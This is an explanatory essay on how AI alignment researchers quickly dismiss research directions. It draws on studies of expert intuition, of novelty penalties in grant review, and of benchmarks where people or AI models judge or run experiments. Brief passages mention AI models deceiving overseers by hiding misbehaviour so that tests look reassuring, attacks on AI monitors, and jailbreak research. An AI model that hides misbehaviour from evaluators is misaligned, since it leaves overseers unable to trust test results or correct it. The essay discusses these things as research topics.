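# Fast intuitive dismissal of research directions in AI alignment: when it helps and when it harms

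## What fast dismissal is, and why alignment research cannot avoid it

AI alignment research is the effort to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, including systems more capable than the people who check them. Researchers think of far more projects than they can staff. They reject most of these quickly, often within minutes and on intuition, before anyone has run an experiment. This saves a lot of work, but the field can also lose an idea that would have succeeded.

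Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, had experienced safety researchers judge project proposals written by an AI model. Each researcher had 90 minutes for a batch of fifteen, or about six minutes to read, score and comment on each proposal. Baig and colleagues summarise one exchange about a proposal to check whether jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into answering what it would normally refuse, leave fingerprints or side effects. One researcher liked it best of three, as a simple first step for later work to build on. Another marked it down for lack of novelty and complained that it was "just executing the prompt", meaning that it did only what the brainstorming question asked. They discussed it, agreed to differ and kept their rankings, though neither had tested the idea or had time to.

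No decision depended on that verdict. More was at stake in December 2025, when researchers ranked 74 proposals to choose projects for the Anthropic Fellows Program, a four-month fellowship run by the AI developer Anthropic. They had up to half an hour to review each proposal, and they ranked "Structural Interventions for CoT Faithfulness" last. CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. The project would have varied the format of that reasoning, for instance by making the model split a question into parts, and measured whether the reasoning became a more accurate account of how the model reached its answer. The researchers did not know that an AI model had written this proposal too.

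### The work that gets judged

Alignment research covers several kinds of work. The most common is training on human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. Arb Research, a consultancy that reviews the field every year, estimates that the equivalent of more than 500 full-time staff work on this and similar ways of adjusting a model through its outputs. Interpretability researchers try to work out which computations inside the network produce its behaviour. One of their tools that takes relatively little compute is the linear probe, a simple classifier that uses the network's internal activations to detect one thing, such as whether the model is writing secure or insecure code. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge, on the theory that a true claim is easier to defend than a false one. Agent foundations,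 the most abstract of these, is a mathematical and philosophical study of what agents, goals and decisions are, meant to inform the design of systems that do not exist yet.

Each of these is a research direction (or agenda), a line of work with its own aim and method that several people could pursue for months. Fast dismissal means deciding within minutes that a direction is not worth pursuing, based on intuition and without trying it.

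Rejecting a proposal does not always mean rejecting its research direction. In *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, Anthropic's alignment team calls the faithfulness of written reasoning an important and underexplored area and asks for more work on it. The proposal that came last of 74 was in that area. The selectors may have thought the area was worthwhile but the proposed approach was poor, or they may have liked the other 73 projects better.

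### Other ways a direction loses support

Research directions also become inactive for reasons that have little to do with anyone's first impression. Arb Research lists agendas known to be inactive under the heading "Graveyard", but inactivity alone does not show why work stopped. Blaming snap judgement for every inactive direction would overstate the harm it does.

Sometimes a critic has worked out an argument against a proposal. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on alignment theory, ran a contest in early 2022 for methods of "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK), which means getting a model to answer honestly about things it knows, even where its overseers cannot check. It received 197 proposals and gave out 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, worth $274,000 in all. According to *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, the judges evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people in the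 first round and promised to publish summaries along with the counterexamples. A counterexample here is a step-by-step story in which someone trains a model by the proposed method and the model still learns to give false answers. The proposer can check each step for a mistake, which they couldn't do if the critic said only that the method won't work.

The line between an argument and an intuition is blurry in practice. In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (July 2022), Soares went through about ten people's ideas and rejected most of them in a few paragraphs each, including ELK and a plan to train AI systems to be truthful and then ask them whether they were plotting anything. Soares expects AI capabilities to generalise very suddenly at some point, and he saw nothing in the truthfulness plan that would keep the systems truthful when that happens. He paraphrased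 the plan as "Wouldn't it be nice if the tricky problems were solved". He also warned that he was not giving full arguments and was "probably misunderstanding the various proposals in important ways". His verdicts are short, but he may not have reached them quickly, since he had already argued with some of the proponents in person. He also gave reasons, so a proponent of the truthfulness plan could respond by showing that truthfulness would survive that sudden change.

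In other cases people drop a direction after trying it. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda explained why the interpretability team he leads had moved away from its ambitious goal of reverse-engineering models. The team now prefers problems on today's models where it can measure whether a method helps. Some interpretability researchers still pursue the ambitious goal, but Nanda's team had worked on it before deciding to change direction.

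A direction can also go unexplored because nobody is free to work on it, even when many people think it is promising. Anthropic would like to see progress on many of the topics in its recommendations but lacks the capacity to pursue them itself. One is a kind of anomaly detection that would automatically flag inputs a strong model understands and a weaker one does not. Anthropic knew of no existing work on it. From outside, this looks the same as rejection, because in both cases there are no papers and nobody is working on the topic. More researchers would fix a lack of capacity, but a dismissed direction stays empty as long as the new researchers also dismiss it.

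Finally, a direction may continue under another name. After the ELK contest, the Alignment Research Center turned to the problem of how to formalise the presumption that quantities are independent until shown otherwise, which it described as central to its approach to ELK. By 2025 Arb Research was listing work of this kind under "heuristic explanations", which aims to explain a network's behaviour well enough to predict when an unfamiliar input will make it do something extreme. A reader who looked today for the contest's successors under the name ELK might wrongly conclude that the center had given up.

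The vocabulary has since changed further, and a newcomer would find little in it to connect the work to a contest about honest AI. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* is about "mechanistic estimators", algorithms that read a network's weights and calculate a property of its output without running it on many samples. One of them estimates the average output of a simple layered network over normally distributed random inputs, to within a chosen error. That accuracy is guaranteed on average over settings of the weights, and the method needs less computation than sampling.

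### Why some screening is forced

A screen is any step that sorts research directions into those to try and those to drop. Alignment research needs one because the field is large. The 2025 edition of Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety* divides the field into about 70 agendas and links to about 800 papers and posts, up from about 300 in 2024 and 200 in 2023. Part of that increase comes from a more thorough search, in which the reviewers collected more than 3,000 candidate links. They estimate that the field itself grows by around 20% a year.

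The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry and call the result shallow. At that rate, 70 entries take about 140 hours, or three and a half working weeks, just to learn roughly what everyone is doing. The list covers only directions that somebody decided to pursue, and the reviewers admit that they mostly capture "legible work on legible problems", the kind one can already write a paper about. The list leaves out ideas that people rejected in conversation, which nobody has counted.

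Trying a research direction takes far more time and money than reading a proposal for it. A project in the Fellows Program takes two fellows four months, with $15,000 a month for computing. Running all 74 proposals from the December 2025 round would have taken one person about 49 years and used about $4.4 million in computing. One reviewer giving each proposal the full half hour would need 37 hours. Even four months may not be enough to learn whether a direction succeeds, since Nanda's team needed longer than that to change its mind.

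Any group with access to a good AI model can now produce more plausible research proposals in a day than the whole field could try in a year. For their study, Baig and colleagues had a model write 80 proposals for each of 67 questions, 5,360 in total, and kept 135. The same model, prompted to grade and select, rejected most of the others.

Trying out ideas is also getting easier, at least in some areas. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that its automated alignment researcher, a version of its model Claude that devises and tests methods, had made more than 150 attempts at reducing deceptive behaviour in a small open model. Across ten different alignment failures, it closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to perfect performance. On deception, its best method did 20% better than the best proposal from 28 human safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each but could not revise their ideas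 in light of results. When trials are this easy to run, there is little point in guessing beforehand which of 150 ideas to test. But this only works if a computer can score the outcome. No such score exists for a new definition of agency, or for a method meant to hold in systems nobody has built, so people will go on using judgement to choose among ideas of that kind for some time.

Scarcity forces the field to turn ideas away, but researchers can choose how. A group could draw lots, run a pilot (a small, quick experiment that shows whether a direction deserves a full trial), or have two people argue for an hour. Six minutes of intuitive judgment is the quickest informed option, and whether it is good enough depends on what it gets wrong.

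### What counts as helping

A screen can err by accepting a direction that does not work (false acceptance) or dismissing one that would have worked (false rejection). Researchers use the term "research taste" for the skill of judging which problems and experiments are worth pursuing before their results are known. This skill is supposed to keep both errors rare.

It is tempting to rate a screen by how often it is right, but this goes wrong when few ideas are any good. Suppose that 2 of every 100 proposed directions would work if tried. This share is the base rate, and the figure here is invented. A researcher who rejects all 100 is right 98 times and has found nothing. Fast dismissal helps if it raises a different quantity, the expected value of the working directions found, per unit of research effort, in the time available:

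(expected total value of the directions that work and get a full trial in time) ÷ (effort spent on screening + effort spent on trials)

Fast dismissal shrinks the denominator of this fraction by saving minutes of reading and months of work on hopeless projects. But when it rejects a good direction, it also shrinks the numerator, by an amount that depends on what that direction was worth. Losing one direction that would have solved a central problem can outweigh the benefit of many correct rejections.

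A research direction can also succeed without being very valuable. Soares endorses interpretability research and wants more of it, but expects it to play a supporting part at best in what he regards as the hard problem. Someone with a different view of that problem would value the same success more. Two researchers can therefore agree on every forecast about a direction and still disagree about whether to drop it. Time also matters, because a theory that takes thirty years to develop is worth little to someone who expects dangerous systems in three.

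### Why false rejections are seldom noticed

Researchers can learn from a false acceptance more easily than from a false rejection. After a false acceptance, fellows have spent four months on a project that produced a computing bill and a disappointing result, and those involved remember this and choose differently next time. A false rejection leaves no such evidence, because only the experiment it prevented could have exposed the mistake.

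The written record does not make up for this. A direction that nobody started produces no papers, so it won't appear in a literature review or on a list of inactive agendas. Researchers also mostly don't record why they reject a direction. Arb Research searched for published criticism of each agenda and found technical critiques "somewhat rare", though it thinks it missed many. In their study of research judgement, Baig and colleagues had no outcomes to compare the researchers' verdicts with, so they measured how far the researchers agreed with one another, which counts a shared mistake as agreement.

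A false rejection is discovered when someone pursues the rejected idea anyway, or when a group deliberately tries a sample of the ideas it has turned down. The first happens by luck, and mostly with ideas that had a stubborn advocate. The second takes months of work on projects that the funders have already judged to be poor. The selectors of December 2025 can find out how their chosen projects went, but they would learn whether they were right to rank the faithfulness proposal last only if someone ran it.

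## When an expert's quick judgement deserves trust

Some people make good decisions in seconds. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 fire commanders, who had an average of 23 years' experience, about difficult, non-routine fires. They examined 156 points at which a commander could have acted differently. The commanders showed signs of comparing two or more options at fewer than 12% of those points. At over 80%, they recognised the situation as typical of a kind they knew, and the usual response came to mind with it.

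According to an account of the study on the USDA Forest Service website, the commanders told interviewers that they had never made any decisions and had simply followed procedures. They described thinking of one option, imagining whether it would work, and going ahead if they thought it would. These descriptions are memories of past fires, and Klein and colleagues treat them as a source of hypotheses about how people decide, not as direct observations of it.

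Chess masters seem to work in a similar way. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), cite an estimate that a master recognises 50,000 to 100,000 patterns on sight, which take about ten years of serious play to learn. A good move comes to mind because the position resembles earlier ones.

If research judgement works like this, a proposal reminds a researcher of earlier projects, and their outcomes produce a feeling about the new one. That feeling can only be as good as the set of projects the researcher has to draw on.

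### The two conditions

Kahneman, who had spent his career showing how intuition goes wrong, and Klein, who had spent his studying experts whose intuition works, expected to disagree about when to trust it. They mostly agreed that an expert's intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough that some cues reliably predict what happens next, and the expert must have had a chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

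A regular environment can still be uncertain. A good poker player loses many hands but bets better than a beginner and improves with practice. By contrast, the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experienced experts forecast distant political events no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein conclude that the task itself is impossible, so practice would not help.

People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. They retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often had a hunch that a patient on his ward was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, which gave them the disease and made his hunches look accurate.

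When the conditions aren't met, people still have intuitions, and these feel just like reliable ones. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, and he felt that he knew each candidate and could tell how well he would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt that he could tell. He and Klein explain that confidence depends on how well the information fits together, whatever its quality, so a few pieces of weak evidence that point the same way can make someone very confident.

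People also swap a hard question for an easier one without noticing. When people hear that a student read fluently at age four and have to guess her university grades, most guess grades as impressive as her early reading, although the two are only weakly related. Someone reading a proposal could similarly answer "does this sound like good research?" instead of "would this work?"

Skill at one task often doesn't carry over to a related one. Auditors, for example, can be expert at checking accounts receivable but much worse at spotting fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is the norm. It makes overconfidence more likely, because professionals who get plenty of encouraging feedback on short-term judgements may feel just as sure of their long-term ones.

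### Three judgements about alignment research

Suppose a researcher dismisses a proposal because the linear probe at its centre will fail on held-out data (examples not used to train the probe). Anyone can test that prediction in days. The problems that spoiled earlier probes, such as too few examples or labels that track a text's topic instead of the property of interest, will probably spoil this one too. A researcher who trains one probe a week also sees about fifty outcomes a year. Both conditions for trusting intuition, recurring patterns and frequent feedback, hold reasonably well here, so this person's quick "no" is real evidence. Unfortunately, it also saves the least time, since running the probe would have taken only days. Quick experiments give fast feedback, so intuition tends to be best trained on the questions where the field needs it least.

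Now suppose the objection is that a method will stop working within the next few generations of models. Finding out whether that is right takes a year or more. Even a researcher with ten years in the field has followed only a few methods through a few such changes, far fewer cases than a chess master has seen. It is also unclear how regular the environment is, because new models differ from old ones in both training and capabilities, so a lesson from one change may not apply to the next. Outcomes are hard to interpret too, since a method can disappear because it broke or because people lost interest in it. An experienced researcher probably knows something useful here, but much less than about probes.

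The third objection is that a method will not work on systems more capable than their overseers. Researchers get little or no direct feedback on this judgement, because the overseers by assumption cannot reliably tell good behaviour from bad. Researchers can build stand-ins, for instance by having a weak model supervise a stronger one on questions whose answers the researchers know. This trains their intuition about the stand-ins, but whether that intuition carries over to systems more capable than their overseers is in dispute.

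Alignment researchers could make the physician's mistake too. A model that successfully hid its misbehaviour would produce the same reassuring test results as a model that behaved well. Each time this happened, researchers would put more trust in a method that had failed, so more experience would make their judgement worse.

Experience has trained researchers to judge whether an experiment will work on today's models and give a readable result. It has barely trained them to judge whether an approach will last, and even less to judge whether it can work on much more capable systems. Dismissals of the last two kinds may still be correct, and there may be good arguments for them, but the critic's years in the field add little to those arguments. A senior researcher's hunch that a method will hold for superhuman systems is likewise no better trained than a colleague's hunch that it won't.

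A single intuitive objection can cover all of these. A researcher who has been right about probes all year may feel just as sure about superhuman systems, so it helps to ask whether their objection is about probes or superhuman systems.

### Why unfamiliar ideas score badly

When experts judge a proposal by matching it to past cases, a new kind of idea won't feel promising to them because it doesn't resemble any past success. It may also resemble a past failure on the surface.

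Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, looked for this effect in a competition for medical research grants. A leading American medical school invited proposals on endocrine disease and received 150, averaging about six pages. The organisers recruited 142 accomplished researchers from the school, both specialists in the disease and non-specialists. Each scored 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10 for likely impact, giving 2,130 scores in total. Evaluators did not know who had written the proposals or what other evaluators thought of them.

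Boudreau and colleagues measured a proposal's novelty as the share of its keyword pairs that had never occurred together in PubMed, a database with some 21 million articles. A professional librarian assigned the keywords from a standard medical vocabulary. After adjustment for topic, the author's publications and features such as length, the most novel proposals scored 2.67 points lower than the least novel (standard error 0.64), a gap about as large as the standard deviation of all the scores. The penalty came mainly from the most novel fifth, and at the low end a little more novelty raised the score.

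This result is less secure than the size of the experiment suggests. The organisers randomised who read each proposal but could not randomise its novelty. The estimate uses only the 689 scores for which they had details of the proposal's author, or roughly fifty proposals at about 14 scores each. Without the adjustments, the penalty shrinks to 0.25 points, which is within the margin of error. Nobody knows how good the proposals were, so the very novel ones may have deserved their low scores. Boudreau and colleagues admit this, but reply that novel projects have more variable outcomes, so accurate evaluators should have disagreed more about them, and the evaluators did not. The reply is weak, because evaluators can agree on a project's average value while knowing that its outcome is very uncertain.

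Their other main finding is more solid because it rests on the random assignment. Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals close to their own field, with the closest pairings scoring about one point below the most distant. Boudreau and colleagues think specialists see more of the flaws. If alignment researchers behave the same way, interpretability researchers will judge an interpretability proposal more harshly than anyone else will, and a specialist's low score will not mean the same as an outsider's.

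*Funding Breakthrough Research. An Update and Research Agenda* (Franzoni and Veugelers, 2025) reviews evidence from the United States and Europe and finds that unconventional projects and people are consistently at a disadvantage with other funders too. The European Research Council, which set out to fund high-risk work, was less likely to select applicants with a record of highly novel papers. At the Novo Nordisk Foundation, individual reviewers scored novel and conventional proposals about equally. The penalty appeared after the panel meetings, where novel proposals were 1.5 to 2 percentage points less likely to be funded than conventional ones with the same average score, against an average success rate of 21.4%. This suggests that individual intuition does not explain the whole effect.

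In *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) examined more than 100,000 grants from the US National Institutes of Health. By each of four measures of risk, riskier grants were less likely to be renewed, and the gap was larger for novice investigators and in newer areas of research.

Journals show the opposite pattern. Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Is novel research worth doing?*, analysed about 27,000 manuscripts submitted to 49 journals in the life and physical sciences. They measured each manuscript's novelty by how unusual the combinations of journals in its reference list were. The most novel fifth had an acceptance rate 5.9 percentage points higher than the least novel fifth, where the average was 32%.

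A likely reason for the difference is that a finished manuscript contains results, so a referee who finds the idea strange can check whether it worked. Someone making a fast dismissal has little to go on except how closely the idea resembles familiar ones. The two sets of studies measure novelty in different ways, though, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Experts can do better than the penalty implies. Kahneman and Klein regard noticing that a case fits no familiar category as a mark of real expertise. A good diagnostician who meets such a case stops trusting the first impression and starts a deliberate search. Similarly, a reviewer who has never seen anything like a research proposal could treat that as a reason to spend an hour on it instead of six minutes.

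### Could the expert spell it out?

Researchers can defend a quick verdict as a compressed argument. On this view, the expert has gone through the reasons so often that they no longer come to mind one by one, but the expert could still explain them if asked.

The best support for this is Kahneman and Klein's account of nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't say how, but interviewers took them through particular cases in detail and drew out a range of cues. Some were missing from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at another hospital confirmed the findings, which became the basis of a training programme.

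The nurses had good reasons for their verdict, but they needed a structured interview, rather than a simple question, to put them into words. A researcher who can't immediately say why a probe will fail may be in the same position, and that shouldn't count heavily against them if they have hundreds of results behind them.

Not every unexplained verdict deserves the same trust. The nurses worked in a regular environment and repeatedly learned from blood tests whether they were right. Intuitions about superhuman systems have had no such correction. If someone cannot explain such an intuition, others have little reason to adopt it, because it has no track record either.

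A fluent explanation doesn't settle whether an expert's quick judgement deserves trust, because the expert may have made up the reasons on the spot. Kahneman and Klein point out that people often cannot explain accurately why they made a decision. The reasons may still be good, but they have to be judged on their premises, without relying on the expert's intuition. Soares's objection to the truthfulness plan, for example, is about systems that don't exist yet, so it depends on his premise that capabilities will generalise suddenly. Some common objections in alignment are much stronger than others once their premises are spelled out.

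One way to check whether a critic has an argument is to ask what change to the proposal would reverse their verdict. A critic with a reason in mind can usually name such a change. Klein also devised the premortem, an exercise in which a team imagines that its plan has ended in disaster and each member spends two minutes writing down why. A reviewer could do this before rejecting a proposal, then spend another two minutes imagining that it had succeeded and writing down how.

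### Training research taste

Nanda, who mentors interpretability researchers, thinks research taste is mostly learned, and he compares learning it to training a neural network. Intuition starts poor and improves with data, but data are scarce. An experiment gives its answer in hours or days, whereas learning whether the idea behind a project was good can take months. He therefore advises beginners to work first on skills with short feedback loops and not to worry if their choice of problems improves slowly.

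He also wants them to learn more from each outcome by writing down a prediction beforehand and working out afterwards what they missed. Before asking a mentor which experiment to run, they should guess the answer, and if they guess wrong, repeat the mentor's reasoning in their own words until they have it right. They can also predict a paper's results before reading them. He warns that people generally become confident well before their intuitions become correct.

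The interpretability researcher Chris Olah describes a similar problem in *Research Taste Exercises* (2021), a set of rough notes. Testing an idea often takes months, so a researcher gets only a few pieces of feedback on their taste each year, perhaps thirty in a decade. Most of his exercises use faster but less reliable feedback instead. In one, the researcher lists ideas, has a mentor they respect rate each from 1 to 10, and discusses the disagreements.

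A student who learns to predict a mentor's ratings learns what the mentor thinks, which helps only as far as the mentor's taste is sound. This is very useful for experiments on current models, where results have corrected the mentor many times. For methods meant to control superhuman systems, the student may only be learning an untrained intuition, and will feel more confident in it because the mentor agrees. Olah tells readers that their collaborators and advisers have probably shaped their taste, and asks them to list ways their community has been wrong in recent years and to make the best case for a rival school. He also quotes the machine learning researcher Christian Szegedy, who says that most of his research errors came from listening to the criticisms of mentors he respected. Olah thinks there is a lot of truth in this but warns of survivorship bias, since people who ignored their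 mentors and failed are less likely to be giving advice.

Another of Olah's exercises uses real outcomes and takes almost no work. Researchers who brainstorm have tens or hundreds of ideas for each one they try, and other people eventually publish some of the rest. He suggests comparing those results with what one had expected. Researchers could check their dismissals the same way if they kept a dated list of rejected ideas and the reason for each, although they would get feedback only on ideas that somebody else tried.

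## How well researchers and AI models judge ideas before they are tried

A private list of rejected ideas gives one researcher a little feedback. Since 2025, several groups have collected judgements of untried ideas from many researchers, and two of the studies could compare those judgements with the results when someone tried the ideas.

### Predicting which of two ideas works better

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, asked 25 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI concerned with text, to predict which of two ideas would score better on a set of benchmarks, or standard tests. The ideas in each pair had the same goal, such as jailbreaking a model, and came from a published paper that had compared them, so Wen and colleagues knew the answer. Five researchers judged each of the 45 pairs. They worked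 on topics they knew, 68% had published on theirs, and they took an average of 9.1 minutes per judgement.

The majority vote was right on 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%), no better than chance. The best expert on each topic got only 60.0%, even though Wen and colleagues chose these experts by their results on the same 45 pairs, which gave them an advantage. A version of GPT-4.1 that the team had trained on 6,000 earlier pairs and given a tool for finding papers got 64.4%.

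Forty-five pairs is a small sample, so the experts' true accuracy on pairs like these could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 63%, and the model got only seven more pairs right than they did. Wen and colleagues also chose these pairs to be challenging. Their model scored 77% on the full set of 1,585 pairs, and the experts might have done better there too. Still, nine minutes of expert thought helped very little when both ideas were good enough to appear in a published comparison.

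The trained model's 77% is evidence against one possible explanation, that nobody could have predicted these results, just as Tetlock's experts could not predict distant political events. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) found further evidence against it in a follow-up, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*. They collected 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards and trained a small model on most of them. It picked the winner in 77.1% of the test pairs, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5, a much larger model without that training.

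The descriptions therefore contained clues that the experts missed. Researchers get little practice at finding such clues, even if they run experiments every week, because they usually see the results when they read about other people's methods. The trained models had seen thousands of pairs along with the answers. Wen and colleagues also report that the experts often wrongly preferred an idea with a lot of mathematics to a simpler one that was better.

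### Scores before and after the work

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, paid researchers to carry out ideas that reviewers had already scored. The 43 ideas were for new ways of prompting language models, and 19 came from human experts and 24 from an AI model. Each of the 43 researchers chose some topics, received a random idea from one of those topics, and spent an average of 103 hours on it. Other experts then scored the finished papers and code without knowing where the ideas had come from.

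Before the ideas were tried, reviewers gave the AI model's ideas an average overall score of 5.4 out of 10 and the human ideas 4.6. Afterwards, the averages were 3.4 for the model's ideas and 4.0 for the human ones. The model's ideas lost nearly two points on effectiveness, while the human ideas stayed almost level. The difference between these falls is statistically significant, but the human ideas' lead in the final scores is not when each idea is counted once.

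For screening, the scores of individual ideas matter more than these averages. Si and colleagues found only a weak correlation, on most measures, between an idea's score before the work and its score afterwards. Among the AI model's ideas, those rated most exciting beforehand even tended to be rated less exciting afterwards. A funder who kept only the ideas with the best early scores would have done little better than by choosing at random. Si and colleagues could measure this because they assigned ideas regardless of score.

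The early judgements may have been somewhat better than the correlation suggests. Different people scored the ideas before and after they were tried, and reviewers differ in taste and strictness, which weakens a correlation even when the early scores are informative. The later scores also depend on how well a researcher carried out the idea. All the ideas were small enough to finish in three months.

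The reviewers' comments help explain the change. When judging the proposals, many reviewers assumed that the method would succeed and considered how interesting that would be. One called an idea's prospects "pretty hard to predict" and said the idea would make a solid paper if the experiments went well. After the experiments, almost every reviewer discussed the results. Reviewers also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs, which hardly anyone had mentioned before. Part of the fall came from changes to six of the AI model's ideas, where the researchers replaced the proposed evaluations by human raters with automatic ones. Leaving out those six ideas did not change the conclusions.

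Most of these errors were false acceptances, because reviewers gave proposals the benefit of the doubt. Someone rejecting proposals in bulk is likely to assume that doubtful ones are bad, and neither study measured how often that assumption is wrong.

### How far safety researchers agree

The researchers in those two studies worked on language processing. Baig and colleagues tested safety researchers but could measure only agreement, because nobody has carried out the 135 proposals in their study.

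They recruited ten people through the research fellowship MATS and the research centre Constellation, all with six months to four years of experience in AI safety. There were three proposals for each of 45 questions, and four researchers judged each set of three. Each researcher scored every proposal in the set from 1 to 5 and rated their own confidence as weak, medium or strong. The four then split into pairs, discussed their disagreements for about four minutes per proposal, and individually revised their scores.

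Baig and colleagues then compared each researcher's preference between two proposals for the same question with the preferences of the two people in the other pair, whom that researcher had not talked to. Guessing would give 50% agreement.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
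| All judgements | 53% | 49% |

At first, one safety researcher's preference between two proposals was almost no help in predicting another's. Discussion did not raise agreement overall. Agreement rose only for judgements that researchers held with strong confidence, where it reached 68%. It reached 83% when the researcher had also scored the two proposals at least two points apart.

The high figures come from a small part of the data. Only 58 of the 285 comparisons after discussion involved strong confidence, and only 18 of those also had a two-point gap, so the 83% figure is 15 out of 18. One of the ten researchers supplied 30 of the 58, and three supplied none. The result was similar in a larger sample. When Baig and colleagues compared proposals written for different questions, confident judgements with a two-point gap agreed with other people's scores in 79% of 135 comparisons.

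The discussion's contribution is less clear. Confident judgements agreed 59% of the time before it, and with so few comparisons, the rise to 68% could be luck. Baig and colleagues also averaged the two partners' original scores, which gave 57%, and they conclude that talking adds information that averaging does not. The reasons people gave for disagreeing make this believable.

### Why they disagreed

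Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had an AI model sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. One researcher had misread the proposal in 17% of them, both had found the text confusing in 6%, one did not know about relevant earlier work in 9%, and the two differed over how well the proposal answered the question in 5%. A second reading, a literature search or a short conversation could often clear up these disagreements, which make up 37% of the total.

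The most common cause, at 23%, was that the researchers had different empirical expectations, for example about how well a technique would generalise. A pilot could settle some of these differences, but no pilot on today's models can settle those about how future AI systems will behave. In a further 21%, the researchers weighted importance, tractability and novelty differently, so they could have agreed on every fact and still ranked the proposals differently. The remaining 19% had other causes.

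Paired discussion is a quick remedy for the first group. Two people took an hour to discuss fifteen proposals, after each had spent 90 minutes on them alone. A team with less time could have two people read separately, note their confidence, and discuss only the proposals on which they differ. Even if only one dismissal in ten rests on a misreading, catching it is worth a few minutes of discussion.

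Judgements rated weak or medium in confidence agreed with outsiders at about the rate of chance, both before and after discussion. A reviewer who feels lukewarm about a proposal and isn't sure why therefore gives colleagues almost no reason to drop it. A group could count only confident rejections and send proposals rejected with less confidence to a second reader.

### What agreement leaves out

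In the study by Wen and colleagues, individual experts matched the majority of their group 75.1% of the time, but that majority was right on only 48.9% of pairs. Some matching is automatic because each expert's own vote counts towards the majority. Five people tossing coins would match their majority about 69% of the time. The experts agreed slightly more than that, but their majority was no more accurate than guessing.

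The same could be true of the safety researchers. When two of them talk, one may point out a misreading or pass on a prejudice common in the field. Either effect would raise agreement with a third researcher who shares the prejudice. So the rise to 68% is good evidence that discussion makes judgements more consistent, but weaker evidence that it makes them more correct.

The proposals all came from one model, Claude Opus 4.6, and Baig and colleagues had the weakest ones removed before any researcher saw them. They favoured proposals that resembled the work of experienced human researchers, then had the model rewrite each one several times and kept the best version. Of the researchers' 1,071 scores, 72% were a 2 or a 3. If the proposals really were that close in quality, even people with good judgement would disagree about them.

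The study is therefore better evidence on ranking similar ideas than on discarding poor ones. A safety researcher may be very reliable at rejecting a confused idea in thirty seconds, but these data would not show it. The 83% agreement on proposals with clearly different scores suggests that large differences are easier to see.

But many important decisions concern similar ideas. Fellowships and funders usually receive proposals that their proposers have already filtered and polished. The AI system whose proposal came last of 74 in December 2025 also wrote one about attacks on AI monitors that work from summaries, and the selectors ranked that one 37th. In a separate exercise, Baig and colleagues asked researchers to compare AI-written proposals with similarly worded human ones. Each kind won about half the time, but the researchers also agreed with one another only about half the time, so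 Baig and colleagues regard the result as mostly noise. That exercise did not include confidence ratings or discussions.

### AI models that choose experiments

If people's quick judgements are this noisy, AI models might take over some of the screening. *TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025) divides research taste into a strategic part (choosing a good problem) and a tactical part (designing experiments and interpreting the results). AI models have made much more measurable progress on the tactical part.

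*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models choose experiments on eight open-ended problems in AI development, such as choosing training data or making a model resist adversarial prompts. The model under test described an experiment, a separate AI coder ran it and reported the results, and the model then chose the next one, until it had used 40 hours on one graphics processor. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, with at least two on each problem. The strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best human attempt (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). A run cost about $280 for the model and $9,100 for a human expert.

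The models received a score after each experiment, so TasteVal measures how well they learn from trials more than how well they judge an idea before trying it. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell by about half, though four problems are too few to be sure of the size of the drop. The models mostly combined or adjusted known methods. Jaffe and Sherburn found no component that was new to the literature in 540 submissions from 18 models, or in the human submissions.

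Human experts kept one advantage. The best of them first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, another of the strongest models, rarely repeated an experiment, so it was more likely to mistake random variation for a real improvement.

Jaffe and Sherburn say they did not measure the ability to choose problems worth solving. A model with these skills helps a research portfolio mainly by making trials easier to run, but that doesn't mean it can tell which alignment agendas deserve a trial.

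### AI models that choose the question

In *RTASTE* (Kanke, 2026), six AI models each read seven recent NLP papers and proposed five pilot studies per paper, once working alone and once as a team of copies. They ranked each set of five before any were run. Other AI models then attempted all 415 pilots, regardless of rank, and a panel of three models judged the results.

The panel judged 194 of the pilots sound, valuable and new. A model's top choice was the panel's favourite of the five in 38% of cases, against 20% for a random pick. The order in which the model wrote the pilots could explain this more simply than taste, since its top choice beat the pilot it had written first by only 3 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −8 to 15. The top choices were also no more likely than a random pick to be judged sound, valuable and new.

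The models' rankings favoured safe experiments. The models tended to write down obvious follow-ups first and rank them high, and their first choices produced the predicted result in 47% of cases, compared with 29% for their last choices. However, reviewing models judged that half of the sound pilots that missed their predictions had still produced useful evidence, usually against the hypothesis. A laboratory that ran only each model's first choice could miss some of this evidence.

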